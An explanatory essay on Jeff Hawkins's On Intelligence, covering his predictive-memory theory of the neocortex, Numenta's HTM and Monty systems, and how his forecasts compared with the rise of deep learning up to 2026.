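# Jeff Hawkins's On Intelligence (2004) and its forecast of brain-inspired intelligent machines

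## The theory of the brain in On Intelligence, 2004

In *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins and Blakeslee proposed a theory of how the human brain produces intelligence and forecast that engineers would build intelligent machines on the same principles. Hawkins holds that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, is a memory that stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict its next input. He later founded a company, Numenta, to build machines that work this way. Meanwhile, other researchers built capable machines with deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks by adjusting their connection strengths to reduce error. Hawkins also expected intelligent machines to be among the least dangerous technologies, which put him at odds with people who fear AI.

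Jeff Hawkins is an electrical engineer who founded Palm Computing and Handspring and designed the PalmPilot, a handheld computer. Sandra Blakeslee, who had written about science for the New York Times for over thirty years, helped him write On Intelligence, which is in his voice. Hawkins decided to work on brains in 1979, when he read an article in which Francis Crick, the codiscoverer of the structure of DNA, complained that neuroscience had plenty of data but no "broad framework of ideas". Hawkins asked his employer, Intel, to let him work on the problem, and Intel declined. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology rejected his application in 1981; its AI researchers, as he tells it, saw no reason to study real brains. He became a graduate student in biophysics at Berkeley in 1986, then built a career in handheld computing, partly to pay for the science. In August 2002 he opened the Redwood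 Neuroscience Institute, whose staff studied a single question, how the neocortex works as a whole.

### One algorithm for the whole sheet

The human neocortex is about two millimetres thick and, spread flat, roughly the size of a large dinner napkin. It has perhaps thirty billion neurons, arranged in six layers that differ in the type and density of their cells. Anatomists divide it into regions, which are wired together in a hierarchy. Signals from the eye arrive at the lowest visual region, V1, where a cell fires for a feature as small as an edge at one angle in one spot. V1 feeds V2, V2 feeds V4, and V4 feeds IT, where some cells keep firing as long as a face is anywhere in view. At least as many fibres run down the hierarchy as run up it. Hawkins and Blakeslee complain that most scientists had ignored this feedback for years, and they made it the centre of their theory.

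The other foundation came from Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. In 1978 Mountcastle pointed out that the neocortex looks nearly the same everywhere, with the same layers, cell types and connections in regions for hearing, touch and moving muscles. He proposed that all regions carry out the same operation, and that a region is visual or auditory only because of the input it receives. In his account, the basic unit is the cortical column, a small vertical group of cells running through the layers. Hawkins calls this the most important discovery in neuroscience.

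Hawkins has some striking evidence that the cortex runs a single algorithm. Experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and the animals developed working visual pathways there. People blind from birth use their visual cortex to read braille. Literate adults have a region for written language, although writing is too recent for evolution to have supplied one. This evidence shows that a patch of cortex takes its speciality largely from its input, which is a somewhat weaker claim than that all of the cortex runs the same algorithm. Regions differ in thickness, cell density and mix of cell types, as Hawkins concedes, and V1, the primary visual cortex, has extra divisions in one of its layers. Mountcastle attributed such differences to connections. Hawkins first reports Mountcastle's view as a proposal, then writes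 "Mountcastle was right" within a few pages.

### How the memory makes predictions

Hawkins calls the cortex a memory rather than a computer because neurons are slow. A neuron needs about five milliseconds to fire and reset. A person can tell in half a second whether a photograph contains a cat, so in that time the signal can pass through a chain of only about a hundred neurons. He argues that no computer can do anything interesting in a hundred steps, however many processors share the work, so the brain must retrieve the answer from memory. The argument is weaker than he makes it sound. It limits only the number of sequential steps, while millions of cells may act at each step, and finding a memory by resemblance is itself a computation. It does count against the view he was attacking, that the brain runs long serial programs.

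Hawkins and Blakeslee describe a memory that differs from a computer's in four ways. First, it stores patterns in sequences. People can easily recite the alphabet forwards but barely backwards, because each letter reminds them of the next. "Sequence" here loosely includes the parts of a face, because the eyes jump between them about three times a second. The order isn't fixed, but the same few features keep appearing together.

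Second, part of a remembered pattern is enough to recall the whole. Someone who sees a child's shoes sticking out from behind a curtain thinks of the whole child. Hawkins took the idea from auto-associative memories, artificial networks that feed the output of each model neuron back into the input. Given a damaged version of a stored pattern, such a network restores the original. If the feedback is delayed, the network can also learn a sequence, such as a song, and recall the rest from a few notes.

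Third, stored memories leave out the details of the occasion. An artificial auto-associative memory that has learned a picture of a face fails if every dot moves five pixels to the left, a change most people would not notice. People store what Hawkins calls an invariant representation, a pattern that stays the same while the details of the input change. For example, when a tune is played in a new key, every note is different, yet listeners recognise it at once, so they must have remembered the intervals between the notes.

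The fourth property, hierarchy, is supposed to explain where invariant representations come from. Each region sorts its input into a limited number of kinds and learns which kinds tend to follow one another. It then gives each familiar sequence what Hawkins calls a "name", a group of cells that stays active while the sequence lasts. The name goes up to the next region, where it is a single item in a longer sequence. In this way, speech sounds combine into words and words into phrases. Activity changes more slowly in higher regions. The process also runs in reverse down the hierarchy, so that one stable pattern for the Gettysburg Address unfolds into phrases, then words, then the movements of speaking or typing.

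Regions make predictions by combining the two flows. An invariant memory is too general to predict anything exact, so a region also needs the latest detail. For example, if the next note in a tune should be a major third higher and the last note was C, the region predicts E. When the predicted input arrives, the region keeps sending up the same name. When something else arrives, the mismatch passes up from region to region until it reaches one whose memories can account for it. An event that is new at every level reaches the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories.

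Hawkins also proposes a circuit for this:

- Input from below enters a column at layer 4 and excites the cells in layers 2 and 3, then those in 5 and 6. Layers 2 and 3 send the result up to the next region.
- Cells in layers 2, 3 and 5 also have thousands of synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another, in layer 1, which is mostly a mat of fibres.
- Half of the signals in that mat come from layer 6 of the regions above, and carry the name of the current sequence.
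- The other half come from layer 5 of columns that were active a moment ago, by way of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The detour supplies the delay that an auto-associative memory needs in order to learn what follows what.

Whenever a column fires, its layer 1 synapses that are active at that moment grow stronger. After enough repetitions, these synapses alone can make some of the column's cells fire before any input reaches layer 4. Hawkins calls this early firing a prediction.

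A pianist plays "Somewhere over the Rainbow" in D for someone who has only heard Judy Garland sing it in A flat in the film. The tune leaps up an octave, drops a semitone, then drops a major third. After the first three notes (D, the D above, C sharp), a high auditory region has identified the song. It sends the song's name down through layer 1, where the name meets a trace of the C sharp, and the columns for A begin to fire, although the listener has never heard the song with an A in that place. If the pianist plays B by mistake, the columns for B get strong input at layer 4 without having fired in advance. The region did not predict the note, so the mismatch travels up and the listener notices a mistake. Because B belongs to the key, a region that has learned how Western tunes usually go can resolve the mismatch. Hawkins would expect the disturbance to travel much further up if the piano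 lid had crashed down at that moment instead.

### What was new

Hawkins acknowledges that few parts of the theory were new. He credits D. M. MacKay with proposing in 1956 that an intelligent machine should have an internal mechanism to match what it receives, and quotes the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, who in 2001 called prediction probably the most common brain function. The closest earlier work, which the book lists in its bibliography, is a 1999 model of the visual cortex by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard. In their model, higher areas try to predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower areas send up the remaining error. This scheme, known as predictive coding, already had the downward predictions and upward surprises of Hawkins's theory.

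Hawkins and Blakeslee claim credit for combining existing ideas into one theory. They make prediction the main function of the whole neocortex, where others had treated it as one function among several, and they assign particular jobs to particular layers. They also revise the hierarchy, treating V1 as many small regions so that every region, including the lowest, can form invariant representations from the ones beneath it. Eric Kandel, a Nobel laureate in medicine, agreed in his endorsement of *On Intelligence* that the book was distinctive for how Hawkins had combined and elaborated existing ideas. The theory's breadth made it vague. Unlike Rao and Ballard's mathematical model, which they could run, Hawkins's theory was a description in words. He calls a central step, how a region learns to sort its inputs, "complicated, and not well understood" and assumes that it has already happened.

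### Tests of the theory, and the trouble with the "old brain"

An appendix lists eleven testable predictions. The first is that all areas of the cortex, even the primary sensory ones, should contain cells that become more active before an expected event. Hawkins and Blakeslee reported that Tony Zador's laboratory had already found cells in the auditory cortex of rats that fire when the animal expects a sound, even if none comes. In 2016 Aris Fiser and colleagues found that as mice ran repeatedly through a virtual tunnel, some cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) came to fire before the mice reached a familiar pattern on the wall.

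According to the sixth prediction, some cells in layers 2 and 3 should respond to an unexpected input and stay quiet for an expected one. Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener found good candidates for such cells in 2012. Their mice ran on a ball while the scene on a screen moved in step with them. When the experimenters briefly froze the scene, some cells in those layers of V1 responded strongly to the mismatch. Hawkins had called the prediction novel as far as he knew, but that overstates its novelty, because Rao and Ballard had published a model of predictive coding five years before his book. The result therefore supports predictive coding in general more than it supports his version of it.

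Hawkins staked the most on his ninth prediction, that neurons can detect a few synapses firing together on a thin dendrite, one of the fine branches that receive a neuron's input. The standard model of the time was that a neuron simply adds up all its inputs. Hawkins wrote that it would be hard to keep the theory intact if neurons didn't fire on such precise coincidences. In the year the book came out, Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller stimulated pairs of points on thin dendrites in slices of rat brain. Inputs close together on one branch could produce much more than their sum, while inputs on separate branches merely added up. So the branches do detect coincidences, though this seems to take roughly ten or more synapses, and Hawkins had thought two might be enough.

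These results support the general idea. The fourth and fifth predictions, about the "name" cells, would distinguish Hawkins's theory from similar ones. These cells should take their input mainly from layer 6 of the region above and stay active throughout a learned sequence. Hawkins qualified even these predictions in advance, noting that names might arise in some other way and that a failed prediction would not necessarily disprove the theory.

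Anatomists have a more basic objection to how Hawkins divides the brain. He separates the neocortex, which he considers the seat of intelligence, from the "old brain", his name for nearly all the rest, which supplies hunger, sex and emotion and which people share with reptiles. In his account, evolution added a memory system on top of a reptile's brain. But birds and reptiles have a counterpart of the neocortex, the pallium, whose neurons may be wired similarly despite being laid out differently. The thalamus, basal ganglia and cerebellum also take part in what people call intelligence, and the human thalamus and cerebellum grew along with the cortex. Even Hawkins's 2004 account doesn't separate the neocortex cleanly from the rest of the brain, since it gives important roles to the thalamus and the hippocampus.

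Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who shares much of Hawkins's outlook, has proposed dividing the brain instead into parts that learn from scratch and parts that do not. The learning parts include the neocortex or pallium, the hippocampus, the amygdala and portions of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. They are useless at birth and become more useful with experience, and simple versions of them go back to the earliest vertebrates. The hypothalamus and brainstem do not learn from scratch. This division drops the claim that a new organ was added to an old one, but it preserves the basis for Hawkins's machines, a general learning system that engineers could copy without copying the source of the drives.

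### The case against AI and neural networks

Hawkins thought his theory explained why half a century of work had produced no intelligent machine. AI programmers had followed the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed that a computer counts as intelligent if it can pass for a person in conversation. That let them skip the question of what intelligence is. Each of their programs did only the one thing its makers had designed it for. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, won by being millions of times faster than a human. In Hawkins's view, it did not understand chess, just as a calculator does not understand mathematics.

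Hawkins preferred neural networks to conventional artificial intelligence because they at least learned from examples. The typical network of the 1980s had three rows of model neurons and learned by backpropagation, in which the error at the output passes backwards through the network and adjusts the connections. Hawkins and Blakeslee argue that a model of the brain must deal with time, use feedback and respect the brain's physical structure. The simple networks met none of these requirements. They turned one static pattern into another, the backward flow stopped once training was over, and three rows looked nothing like the cortical hierarchy. Hawkins compares them to a three-transistor amplifier, which is made of the same parts as a computer but doesn't show how a computer works. He wrote that almost none of the more elaborate networks tried to capture the overall design of the neocortex,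 which he considered the only way to build intelligence.

Hawkins thought both camps made the mistake of looking for intelligence in behaviour, since a person lying still in the dark can think and understand. He therefore defines intelligence as the capacity to remember and predict patterns in the world, whether in language, mathematics, physical objects or social situations. This definition makes intelligence a matter of degree and allows for intelligent machines that are nothing like people. It is harder to apply than he acknowledges. He observes that IQ tests consist of prediction tasks, such as predicting which number comes next in a sequence, but the examiner still marks the candidate's written answers, which are behaviour.

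Hawkins's use of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument has a similar problem. In the thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and answers questions in Chinese perfectly. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Hawkins agrees, but says the room would understand if it had a memory like the cortex's and could predict the next Chinese characters and the next events in the story. Searle meant his argument to cover every program, including one that predicts.

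The argument that AI would go on failing depends heavily on this definition. Hawkins knew the standard reply, that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and used the Chinese Room to argue that matching the brain's output is not the same as being intelligent. If that is right, a machine could do everything a person does and still not refute him. But he also made a testable prediction, that computers would go on failing at tasks such as following ordinary speech or telling a cat from a dog as long as their programmers ignored how brains differ from computers.

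### The recipe and the dates

Hawkins's intelligent machine would start with senses, which need not be human ones and could be weather stations spread across a continent. The builder would attach a hierarchical memory that works on the same principles as the cortex, then train it much as people teach children, without programming in rules or facts, until it had a model of its world. Hawkins and Blakeslee put the size of the memory at 32 trillion synapses, which at two bits each comes to 8 trillion bytes, or about eighty of the hard drives in personal computers at the time. Wiring worried them more, because a cell in the cortex may connect to five or ten thousand others and a silicon chip has no room for that many connections. They expected engineers to solve this by letting many connections share one fast wire, as telephone calls share a cable.

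Hawkins made bold forecasts about timing, though he presented them cautiously. He wrote that he was "hesitant to predict when the age of intelligent machines will be a reality", and recalled walking on stage at a conference with a wizard's hat and a crystal ball to make the point that nobody sees the future in detail. Still, he thought "useful prototypes and cortical simulations" might arrive "within just a few years" if enough people worked on the problem. He hoped that within ten years intelligent machines would be "one of the hottest areas of technology and science", and he foresaw their capabilities "evolving rapidly" over "the next few decades".

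Only the first of these forecasts is conditional, and Hawkins presents only the second as a hope. He makes his least qualified forecast in the epilogue, where he urges students and engineers to join him. He writes that the "Intels and Microsofts of a new industry built on hierarchical memories" will start up "sometime within the next ten years", and warns that anyone who waits for the uncertainty to be resolved will be too late.

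## Numenta's attempts to build cortical machines, 2005 to 2026

To start the new industry himself, Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky, his colleague from Palm and Handspring, and Dileep George, a young electrical engineer from Stanford. Their aim, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins* profile, was to reverse-engineer the human neocortex. Numenta is the most direct test of the book's forecast because the theory's author helped choose the company's methods and had two decades to make them work.

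George developed the first version of Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), a tree of identical nodes. Each node learned common patterns, grouped those that tended to follow one another, and passed its parent a probability for each group. He left in 2010 to co-found Vicarious, another AI company, and Numenta went on with a very different design modelled more closely on real neurons.

### How the later HTM works

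Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins described the later version in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2015). It is a single sheet of 2,048 narrow columns, each with 32 model cells. For each input, the 40 columns (2 per cent) that receive the most signals become active. This pattern is a sparse distributed representation, a code in which only a few of many units are active. There are about 10^84 ways to choose 40 columns out of 2,048, and two codes chosen at random share less than one column on average. The network therefore seldom confuses unrelated inputs, and it can hold several predictions at once by overlaying their codes.

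All 32 cells in a column respond to the same input, and the recent past determines which of them fire. Each cell has up to 128 dendrite segments, whose synapses receive signals from other cells in the sheet. When more than 15 synapses on one segment are active together, the cell enters a "predictive state", ready to fire but not yet firing. If its column then becomes active, the predicted cell fires slightly before its neighbours and inhibits them. If an active column contains no predicted cell, all 32 cells fire.

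The network learns by strengthening the segments that predicted correctly. When a predicted cell fires, the synapses that helped to predict it gain 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the idle synapses on the same segment lose 0.1. A synapse has no effect until it reaches 0.5, and new ones start at 0.21, so they need three such gains. After a false prediction, the network slightly weakens the segment responsible.

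Suppose the network receives two sequences, A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. At first it predicts nothing, so all 1,280 cells in B's 40 columns fire, and the same happens with C. With repetition, A comes to predict one particular cell in each of B's columns, a set we can call B′, and X usually predicts a different set, B″. Both sets stand for B because they occupy the same columns, but they lead to different sets of cells for C, one of which predicts D and the other Y. The network therefore keeps track of whether it started from A or X through two identical steps. If B arrives with nothing before it, all of B's cells fire and both versions of C become predicted, so the network predicts either D or Y after C.

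This design keeps only part of the 2004 theory. The segments detect coincidences on thin dendrites, as Hawkins had said neurons must. But Cui and colleagues modelled a single region without feedback from higher ones, so their HTM lacked the hierarchy that was supposed to produce invariant representations.

Numenta's main use for HTM was to spot unusual events in streams of data. Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, define an anomaly score for each moment t:

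s_t = 1 − [π(x_{t−1}) · a(x_t)] / |a(x_t)|

Here a(x_t) is the code for the current input, and π(x_{t−1}) is the prediction from the step before. The dot product counts the active columns that the network had predicted. If the network had predicted 30 of the 40 active columns, the score is 0.25.

Some data fluctuate even when nothing is wrong, so Ahmad and Purdy add a second step. They compare the average of the last ten scores with the mean and spread of the last 8,000. The system raises an alarm only if a normal distribution would produce an average that high less than once in 100,000 times. In a noisy stream, it therefore takes a run of surprises to set off an alarm.

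### The tests

Cui and colleagues compared HTM with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which use learned gates to retain information over many steps and were then the leading deep learning method for sequences. In one test, the models received a stream of sequences like the ones above, separated by random symbols, and had to predict each ending. HTM reached perfect accuracy after a single pass through the data. An LSTM retrained every 1,000 symbols on the latest 9,000 also reached perfect accuracy, but more slowly. When the researchers swapped the endings, HTM recovered quickly, while the retrained LSTM was still training on old examples that contradicted the new ones. An LSTM that learned continuously also recovered quickly, although it had never reached perfect accuracy.

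The researchers also tested the models on real data, having them predict the number of taxi passengers in New York in each half hour, two and a half hours ahead. They tuned the LSTM by hand and retrained it every week, but left HTM at its earlier settings. The two had similar errors, well below those of the three other methods tested. The researchers then altered the data from 1 April, cutting weekday morning traffic by 20 per cent and raising late-evening traffic by 20 per cent. HTM's error came back down in about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

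These results support the modest claim that HTM adapts quickly when a simple data stream changes. The LSTM for the taxi data had just 20 memory cells, and its input was a passenger count, the time of day and the day of the week. HTM also had weaknesses. When the researchers replaced a symbol in the middle of a sequence with a random one, HTM could no longer track the sequence and predicted only about half of the endings correctly. On a test with an artificial grammar, it scored 98.4 per cent, against 100 for the LSTM. *An evaluation of HTM and LSTM for short-term arterial traffic flow prediction* (2019) gives the main finding some outside support. It also found HTM about as accurate as LSTMs, and better when traffic patterns changed.

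Numenta designed its other main test itself. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, a set of 58 files with about 365,000 readings from servers, industrial machines, social media and other sources. People marked the anomalies by hand. A detector gains points for raising an alarm near an anomaly, especially if the alarm is early, and loses points for false alarms and misses. It must use the same settings for every file. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that never raised an alarm would score 0.

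Ahmad and Purdy reported a score of 65.3 for HTM, 47.1 for a detector from Twitter, 35.7 for one from the online marketplace Etsy and 11.0 for random alarms. In one file of temperature readings from a machine, only HTM caught a subtle change before a breakdown. Ahmad and Purdy compared whole detectors, so it is unclear how much of HTM's lead came from the cortical model. They note that their second step, which identifies unusual runs of scores, would also work with other prediction methods.

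Wu and Keogh (2020) argued in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* that most of the examples in popular collections, including those of Yahoo, Numenta and NASA, had at least one of four flaws, and that much of the field's recent progress might be an illusion. One of their complaints, according to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), was that many anomalies are so obvious that a single line of code can find them. This complaint is somewhat less damaging to Numenta's benchmark, since a rule that works on one file must also avoid false alarms on the other 57. *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) cites Singh and Olinsky's objections that the Numenta benchmark's scoring function is not clearly defined in every situation and that the tested detectors were not good enough for practical use.

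### From server monitoring to faster transformers

Numenta's products performed tasks similar to these tests. The company sold HTM as an online service called Grok and built an application that monitored share trading and Twitter for unusual activity. Before the market opened one day in February 2016, the application flagged a burst of tweets about a company's dividend cut, and the share price then fell sharply. Ahmad and Purdy estimated that one large server could run about 5,000 such models if each received a new reading every five minutes.

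Speaking about reverse-engineering the cortex at a conference in December 2014, Hawkins said, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe", as the investor Steve Jurvetson quotes him in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*. A year later, HTM was still far from the machine he had described in 2004. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins wrote that they had tested it only on symbols and simple numerical data and did not yet know whether it could handle speech or video.

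Numenta's commercial business later moved to deep learning, the approach Hawkins had hoped to replace. Its researchers carried over the idea of sparseness. If most of the numbers in a network are zero, a processor can save time and electricity by skipping the multiplications that involve them. Deep learning researchers were already removing weak connections from trained networks for the same reason, so the idea did not require a theory of the cortex.

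By January 2025 Numenta, which listed 20 employees, was describing its business as speeding up transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and cutting their cost and power consumption. Its main product, NuPIC, which shares its name with Numenta's earlier open-source HTM software, lets companies run large language models on ordinary central processors. Hawkins had promised the "Intels and Microsofts" of an industry built on hierarchical memories, but after twenty years his own company was a small supplier to the language-model industry.

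### A model in every column

Meanwhile, Hawkins had revised the theory. In the 2004 version, low regions of the cortex represent small features, and only high regions represent a whole face or cup. According to the Thousand Brains theory, which he and his colleagues published in stages from 2017, every cortical column learns models of whole objects, even columns in V1, which receive input from only a tiny patch of the scene at a time.

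A column can do this because it receives information about movement as well as sensation. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) describes how a column tracks where its patch of skin or retina is on an object and stores each feature with its location. Locations are measured relative to the object, in what Hawkins calls a reference frame. For example, as a fingertip moves over a cup, its column learns that the rim is at one location and the handle at another.

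Hawkins thinks columns represent location with cells similar to grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its position. Neuroscientists found grid cells in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, an area that works closely with the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many regularly spaced places, so one cell can't identify a location, but a combination of cells can. A simplified version in one dimension has three rings of 7, 8 and 9 cells, each with one active cell that moves along by one at every step. Together the rings distinguish 504 positions before the combination repeats. There is some evidence of grid-like activity in the neocortex, but the idea that every column has such cells is still a conjecture.

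One touch is rarely enough to identify an object. One column may sense a curved rim, which could belong to a cup or a bowl, while another senses a handle, which could belong to a cup or a jug. The columns exchange these possibilities through sideways connections until they converge on one object, a process Hawkins calls voting.

In the new theory, invariant representations no longer depend on the hierarchy. A single column can recognise a cup at any angle by inferring the cup's orientation and converting sensory input into the cup's own coordinates. The hierarchy still matters for objects made up of other objects, such as a mug with a logo on it, but Hawkins and his colleagues now call the cortex a heterarchy because many of its connections run sideways or skip levels. Hawkins extends the theory to abstract thought, and suggests that people also store mathematics and politics in reference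 frames.

In a 2019 interview on Lex Fridman's podcast, Hawkins said that machines with human-like intelligence could arrive in less than twenty years if AI researchers adopted his understanding of the brain. He thought the hard part was done. His earlier estimate of "less than five years" expired that December. At the time, simulations of the new theory could recognise abstract, artificial objects, but he and his colleagues had not yet demonstrated a system that could identify everyday objects in three dimensions.

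### Monty

Numenta's first full implementation of the theory is Monty, named after Vernon Mountcastle. The company released the code in November 2024, and in January 2025 it moved the work into a nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, with Viviane Clay as executive director and seven full-time staff. The Gates Foundation provided some of the money. Hawkins became a research adviser and board member, and Numenta promised not to enforce its patents against anyone using the approach.

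In *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins considered copying the cortex the only way to build intelligence. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) sets out a more modest ambition, describing the project's approach as an "alternative, complementary form" of AI.

In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues published the first measurements of what Monty can do. They used a simulator containing 77 household objects, including a mug, a fork and a soup can. Monty sees each object through a small moving patch of 64 by 64 pixels, with colour and depth. A sensor module reduces every view to a location, the orientation of the surface there, and a few features such as colour and curvature. A learning module, which corresponds to a cortical column, stores these as points in the object's reference frame. During training, the researchers showed Monty each object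 from 14 angles and gave it the object's identity and orientation.

To recognise an object, Monty starts with many hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation and a location on the object. After every movement, it works out where it should be under each hypothesis and compares what it senses with the points stored nearby. A match adds evidence for a hypothesis, and a surface facing the wrong way counts against it. Shape matters most because a wrong colour doesn't count against a hypothesis. Monty stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead. It can also choose its next move to decide between the two leading candidates. For example, if they are a mug and a soup can, it looks where the handle should be.

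Leadholm and colleagues then made the task harder in stages:

| Condition | Objects identified correctly | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Angles seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Same angles, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| As above, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% | 7° |

When several learning modules looked at neighbouring patches and voted, they needed far fewer movements to reach an answer and were about as accurate.

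The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, deep networks that take in a whole image at once. To make the comparison fairer, they kept Monty's sensor in one place. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50 per cent correctly and a transformer trained from scratch about 30 per cent, where guessing would give 1.3 per cent. After eight views of each object, around 600 in all, Monty reached 88 per cent. A transformer already trained on 14 million images recognised the objects about as well as Monty but was worse at judging their rotation. When the researchers taught the objects one at a time, this transformer forgot the earlier ones, while Monty retained nearly all of them.

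Monty needed about 528 million times less computation to train than the pre-trained transformer, but that figure includes all of the transformer's earlier training on more than 21,000 categories, while Monty learned only 77 objects. The transformer trained from scratch is a better comparison, and Monty still used several orders of magnitude less computation. Monty also began with an advantage, because its designers had built in the geometry of surfaces and rotations, which a transformer has to learn. A drawback of Monty's method is that the work of recognising an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned.

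Monty is also a looser copy of the cortex than Hawkins once demanded. It has no model neurons or grid cells, and uses ordinary three-dimensional coordinates and rotation matrices instead. It keeps a running list of weighted hypotheses, similar to a method roboticists use to find a robot's position on a map. The results are good evidence that reference frames and movement help a machine learn shapes from few examples. They are much weaker evidence that the cortex works this way, and they provide no evidence about language or abstract thought.

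Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested Monty on objects that move or consist of other objects, on actions that change the world, or on learning without labels. The Thousand Brains Project's *2025/10* (2025) review shows that in late 2025 the project's staff were still working out how to represent the behaviour of objects. Hawkins's goals for 2026, set out in the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025) video, were a larger community, a platform others can build on, and new capabilities for Monty. By April 2026, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) review, the team had merged 197 code changes in three months, improved Monty's handling of objects made of parts, and built a prototype link to MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It had also finished preparing its code for an experiment with medical ultrasound, one of the first practical uses the researchers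 have in mind.

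## How the book's forecasts turned out as deep learning advanced, 2004 to 2026

While Numenta's researchers were still preparing Monty for its first practical uses, other companies were using deep learning for most of the tasks that Hawkins had proposed for intelligent machines in the last chapter of *On Intelligence*. These companies did not follow his approach, although their methods had more in common with it than he acknowledged.

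### Deep learning and the recipe

In a deep network, the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers usually set the weights by backpropagation, which, as Quanta Magazine (2021) recounts, Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published in 1986. The program works back from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it, then changes each weight w slightly, in the direction that reduces the error L:

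w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. A synapse in Hawkins's 2004 circuit needs no error signal from the network's output, because it grows stronger whenever it is active as its own column fires. Developers of deep networks also usually train a network and then fix its weights for use, whereas the cortex never stops learning. They do not try to copy the cortex's six layers or its cell types.

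Like Hawkins's machine, a deep network learns from data instead of following programmed rules, and its higher layers build on what the lower ones detect. A large language model also learns by prediction. During training, it gives a probability p to each possible next piece of text, and its error is −log₂ p for the piece that follows. If it gave that piece a probability of one in four, the error is 2 bits. To write, the model adds its prediction to its input and predicts again. Hawkins explained imagination in much the same way, as predictions that become inputs.

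Deep learning also took ideas from neuroscience, as *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) points out. For example, the networks long used for images derive from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about the visual cortex. The dispute was over how closely to follow the brain. In a talk quoted in The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014), Hinton said his rule was to start with methods that work and make them more like the brain only when that helps. Hawkins told The Register that deep learning was "not a brain theory" and that researchers had gone wrong for fifty years by starting with still images.

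Some of his opponents partly agreed with that last point. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, said that most deep learning of the time assumed "a static representation", and he expected time to matter more as researchers moved on to video and whole sentences. Andrew Ng, who had helped found the Google Brain research team, said that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to learn from sequences. Hawkins was right that deep learning had this gap, but Google researchers filled it three years later with the transformer, which did not require a theory of the cortex.

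Hawkins may also have helped bring about deep learning. Steven Byrnes reports that Hawkins helped convince Ng, then a young professor, that one simple learning algorithm could reach general intelligence if scaled up. An online post, *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, describes an interview in which Ng credited Hawkins with publicising this "one learning algorithm" hypothesis and said it had pushed him towards work that might lead to general AI. Ng's own words in *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014) are less specific. He gave Hawkins "a lot of credit" for inspiring AI researchers. In 2012 Ng and his colleagues trained a large network on ten million unlabelled stills from YouTube, and one of its units learned to respond to cats.

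### Speech, sight and driving

Hawkins hedged most of his forecasts about applications. He wrote that smart cars and machines that understand language seemed possible, but that he was not saying engineers would definitely build them. He therefore deserves modest credit where engineers succeeded. He was much more confident about the method, a hierarchical memory that works like the cortex.

In 2004 dictation software made mistakes that a child would have noticed, which Hawkins blamed on its failure to understand the words. In 2016 Microsoft researchers built a deep learning system that made about six errors per hundred words on recorded telephone calls, no more than professional transcribers made. Language models can now do the rest of what he wanted, such as acting on a spoken request to move a child's basketball game in the family calendar.

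Computer vision improved just as quickly. In 2007 Microsoft researchers proposed keeping automated programs off websites by asking visitors to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, because computers were so bad at it. Early in 2014 the winner of a competition using the same collection of photographs got about 99 per cent right with a deep network. Hawkins had expected computers to keep failing at this task as long as programmers ignored how the brain works. By the end of 2014 Google researchers had a network that wrote captions for photographs that were not in its training data.

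Self-driving cars took longer. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried members of the public without a driver in Phoenix since 2020, and later expanded to other American cities. Hawkins had suggested that a smart car might use senses that people lack, and Waymo's cars use radar and laser sensors as well as cameras. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. But Waymo operates only in areas it has prepared, which falls short of Hawkins's standard of driving on all types of roads in all conditions.

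### Weather and proteins

Hawkins expected more from machines with senses unlike ours. He imagined a cortex-like memory attached to weather stations fifty miles apart, which would learn to predict storms the way people learn to predict moving objects. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, comes surprisingly close to this idea. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next, repeating until the forecast covers ten days. It beat the leading physics-based system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

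GraphCast is a deep network, though, and it learned from a reconstruction of past weather rather than directly from weather stations. The reconstruction combines observations with a physics-based model of the kind Hawkins dismissed as working "without understanding". He also hoped that a weather machine would discover new large-scale patterns like El Niño, and good forecast scores don't show that GraphCast has found any.

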